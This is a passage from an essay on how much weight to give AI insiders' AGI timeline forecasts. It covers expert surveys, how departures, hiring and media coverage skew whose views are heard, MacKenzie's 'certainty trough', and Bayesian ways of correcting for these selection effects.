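A larger study found much less disagreement between groups. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry and 25 AI policy specialists about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The middle half of the economists put its probability at between 7% and 20%. For the AI industry and policy groups combined, the range was 5% to 20%. The groups differed more about the consequences. The economists' median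 forecast for annual economic growth around 2050 under this scenario was 3.5%, and the AI specialists' was 5.3%.

This is good evidence that working in AI doesn't by itself make people expect AGI soon. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because Karger and colleagues also recruited from AI start-ups and pooled industry staff with policy specialists in most of their results. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Researchers who think they have two years left to influence AGI may be especially unwilling to spend that long on a survey.

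Outside experts still give much later dates than the company leaders. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall midpoint is about 2057, almost three decades after Hassabis's latest estimate. However, the survey used a demanding definition, which required AGI to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person.

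The outsiders' dates are no more reliable as a standard. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours. Outsiders are also a selected group, since some of the academics who expected the fastest progress have left for the companies.

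Studying AI closely may shorten people's timelines even if they never join a company. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Samotsvety's members may have studied AI because they already thought it was important. But in 2022 the team had itself expected AGI later, so its members' prior views can't explain all of the difference. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts probably explains some of it.

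### What agreement among insiders is worth

Suppose one researcher's opinion that AGI is near has a likelihood ratio of 4/3. If ten researchers reached that opinion independently, a listener who started at 50% could multiply the ratios and reach 95%. But if all ten had been convinced by the same paper and applied to the same company, their opinions would provide roughly as much evidence as one opinion, and she should stop at 57%. If the company hired only people who already held that opinion, she would learn nothing from hearing its staff repeat it.

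The best reply is that insiders see progress before anyone else. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had seen earlier arguments against fast progress proved wrong. This advantage could grow. Of the 20 participants who had a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. METR's work at Anthropic has already shown that unreleased models can provide evidence of an acceleration that outsiders would struggle to see.

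However, Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An insider's opinion therefore deserves extra weight, but more so on the pace of progress over the next year than on the date of AGI.

Agreement between people from different institutions is more informative than agreement between colleagues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) lists Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic as authors, along with Hinton, Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. No single company hired all these people, so one company's recruiting can't explain why they all take the possibility seriously. But people who dismiss a question don't usually help write a paper about it, so even this group is partly selected.

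### Who leaves

Departures can change the balance of opinion in a company without anyone changing their mind. A company might have 100 researchers, half of whom expect AGI soon. If 30% of that half leave over a year, perhaps because they are frightened or want to start their own companies, and 10% of the others leave too, only about 44% of the original researchers who remain expect AGI soon.

| | Expect AGI soon | Do not | Share who expect it soon |
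|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Leave | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Stay | 35 | 45 | 44% |

All 100 people believe exactly what they did at the start, but the departures could mislead an observer. A journalist who interviewed the leavers might wrongly conclude that they had seen something alarming, because three-quarters of them expected AGI soon. Belief in early AGI among the staff has also fallen from 50% to 44%, which a survey of those who remain could mistake for a sign that progress had stalled.

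Different departure rates can produce the opposite pattern. If 10% of the believers leave and 30% of the others do, perhaps because they are tired of hearing about AGI, only a quarter of the leavers expect it soon. Believers' share of those who stay rises to 56%. Observers could then repeat the August 2024 explanation that people leave because AGI is far away, although again nobody has learned anything new about when it will arrive.

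Hiring can hide these changes. If the company in the table replaced its 20 leavers with 20 new people, 16 of whom expect AGI soon, believers would make up 51% of the staff. A yearly survey would show almost no change, although many of the original believers had left. Without replacements, a second year at the same rates of leaving would reduce the believers' share to 38%.

### Who is heard

Most people who leave an AI company never publicly explain why. Suppose that 60% of the leavers who expect AGI soon (believers) speak out, because they have a warning to give, and 20% of the others (doubters) do. In the company in the table, the public then hears from nine believers and one doubter, so 90% of the former employees in the news expect AGI soon, although only half the staff did. In the company with the opposite pattern, the public hears from three believers and three doubters, so the leavers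 seem evenly divided, although doubters outnumber believers among them by three to one.

News editors narrow the sample further by choosing people who are famous or frightened. They rarely cover an engineer who moves to a competitor for better pay, or one who considers resigning but stays. Evan Hubinger's fears made the news even though he hadn't resigned, but only because he replied to a colleague's widely read resignation. Publicity also makes exits seem closer together than they were. Bilal Chughtai's warning came out two months after he left DeepMind, but just after Jacob Coxon's warning, when reporters were already looking for such stories.

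Other people have reasons to keep quiet. In the past, some people who left OpenAI had signed agreements not to criticise it. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, former employees who own shares may not want to say anything that could lower the price. This financial reason is particularly strong for those who think AGI is far away, if investors are buying shares in the hope of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is near and dangerous also risks money by calling for a ban, but may feel a duty to speak.

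Predictions go through a similar filter. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others leave it out. Anyone collecting predictions from the books would find only the five dates in the first half of the century. An executive who expects AGI in 2060 likewise has little to announce, and a conference is unlikely to invite him to talk about it.

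### The certainty trough

Confidence also depends on how close someone is to the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on 140 interviews with missile guidance engineers, military officers and officials for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how American nuclear missiles became accurate. He later argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people closest to a technology are not always the most confident in it.

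The certainty trough is a dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they know what could be wrong with it. It is lower among people who rely on the technology but didn't produce the evidence for it, and highest among people who are hostile to the technology or committed to an alternative. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, preferred bombers to missiles and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about MacKenzie's work. The post objects that the graph's single axis combines how well people know the evidence, which separates engineers from officers, with what they want the government to buy, which separated Goldwater from both.

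If this pattern holds, AI researchers should be less certain than the executives who promote their work, and critics such as Gary Marcus should have the most doubts. Some of the evidence fits. Two months after Altman's confident blog post about building AGI, Carlini (2025) wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he had "very wide error bars". He would not have been surprised if language models surpassed experts at most economically useful mental work in three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. Ryan Greenblatt's impression that few people at Anthropic shared the company's official timeline also fits.

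To explain executives' confidence, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that charismatic leaders use hype to build communities of believers, and that hype creates an illusion of certainty about the future. Selection may also contribute, because founders who keep telling investors they don't know when their product will work would have trouble raising billions of dollars.

Other evidence doesn't fit the graph. Noam Brown said that Altman's confidence matched the median view of OpenAI's researchers. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path, even though they were closer to the work. Amodei and Hassabis are hard to place because both are scientists who now run companies. Amodei's willingness to give odds suggests that he recognises the uncertainty. Altman and Musk fit the role of confident promoter better.

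Myanna Lahsen found a similar difficulty when she studied climate modellers. It was hard to separate the people who produced knowledge from those who used it, and the modellers were sometimes less able than certain users to see their models' faults. In AI, too, a user such as Patel, who wants models to learn from his feedback, may notice a weakness that a researcher who mainly tests them on code would miss. Even if researchers are less certain than executives, that would be a reason to widen the range of dates, but not necessarily to move it later.

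### How to correct for selection

A reader can start by counting everyone who left a team over a fixed period, including those who said nothing. Online profiles often show where they went. If two people out of 40 left with warnings and the other 38 took similar jobs at competitors, the warnings may still be correct, but the departures as a whole provide little evidence about AGI.

Comparing leavers with the people who stayed also helps. In the company in the table, 20% of the staff left and 80% stayed, so weighting the two groups' opinions by those shares gives the figure for the whole group, 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 44%, or 50%. Anonymous surveys of current staff, or open letters that many of them sign, can provide some of the missing information about those who stayed.

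Opinions people recorded before joining a company, like Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, are especially useful because inside information can't have shaped them. If a person's timeline becomes much shorter after joining, the reason may be inside evidence or the influence of colleagues. A change that lasts after the person leaves is more convincing, because they no longer work with those colleagues.

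A researcher's departure is most informative when what they say on leaving contradicts their known opinions. Suppose a researcher who has predicted early AGI for years leaves her company, and there is a 95% chance she would say AGI is near if it is, and a 90% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was near would move to only 51% after hearing her say so. Now suppose a well-known sceptic leaves, and the chances of him saying the same thing are 20% if AGI is near and 4% if it isn't. The same listener would move from 50% to 83% after hearing him. A real example would have been Yann LeCun leaving Meta to warn that language models were about to reach human-level intelligence, which would have been remarkable.

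Even then, it matters how many sceptics could have made the news by changing their minds. At the rate in this example, if 100 sceptics left AI companies while AGI was still far off, about four would announce that it was near, and reporters would probably find all four.
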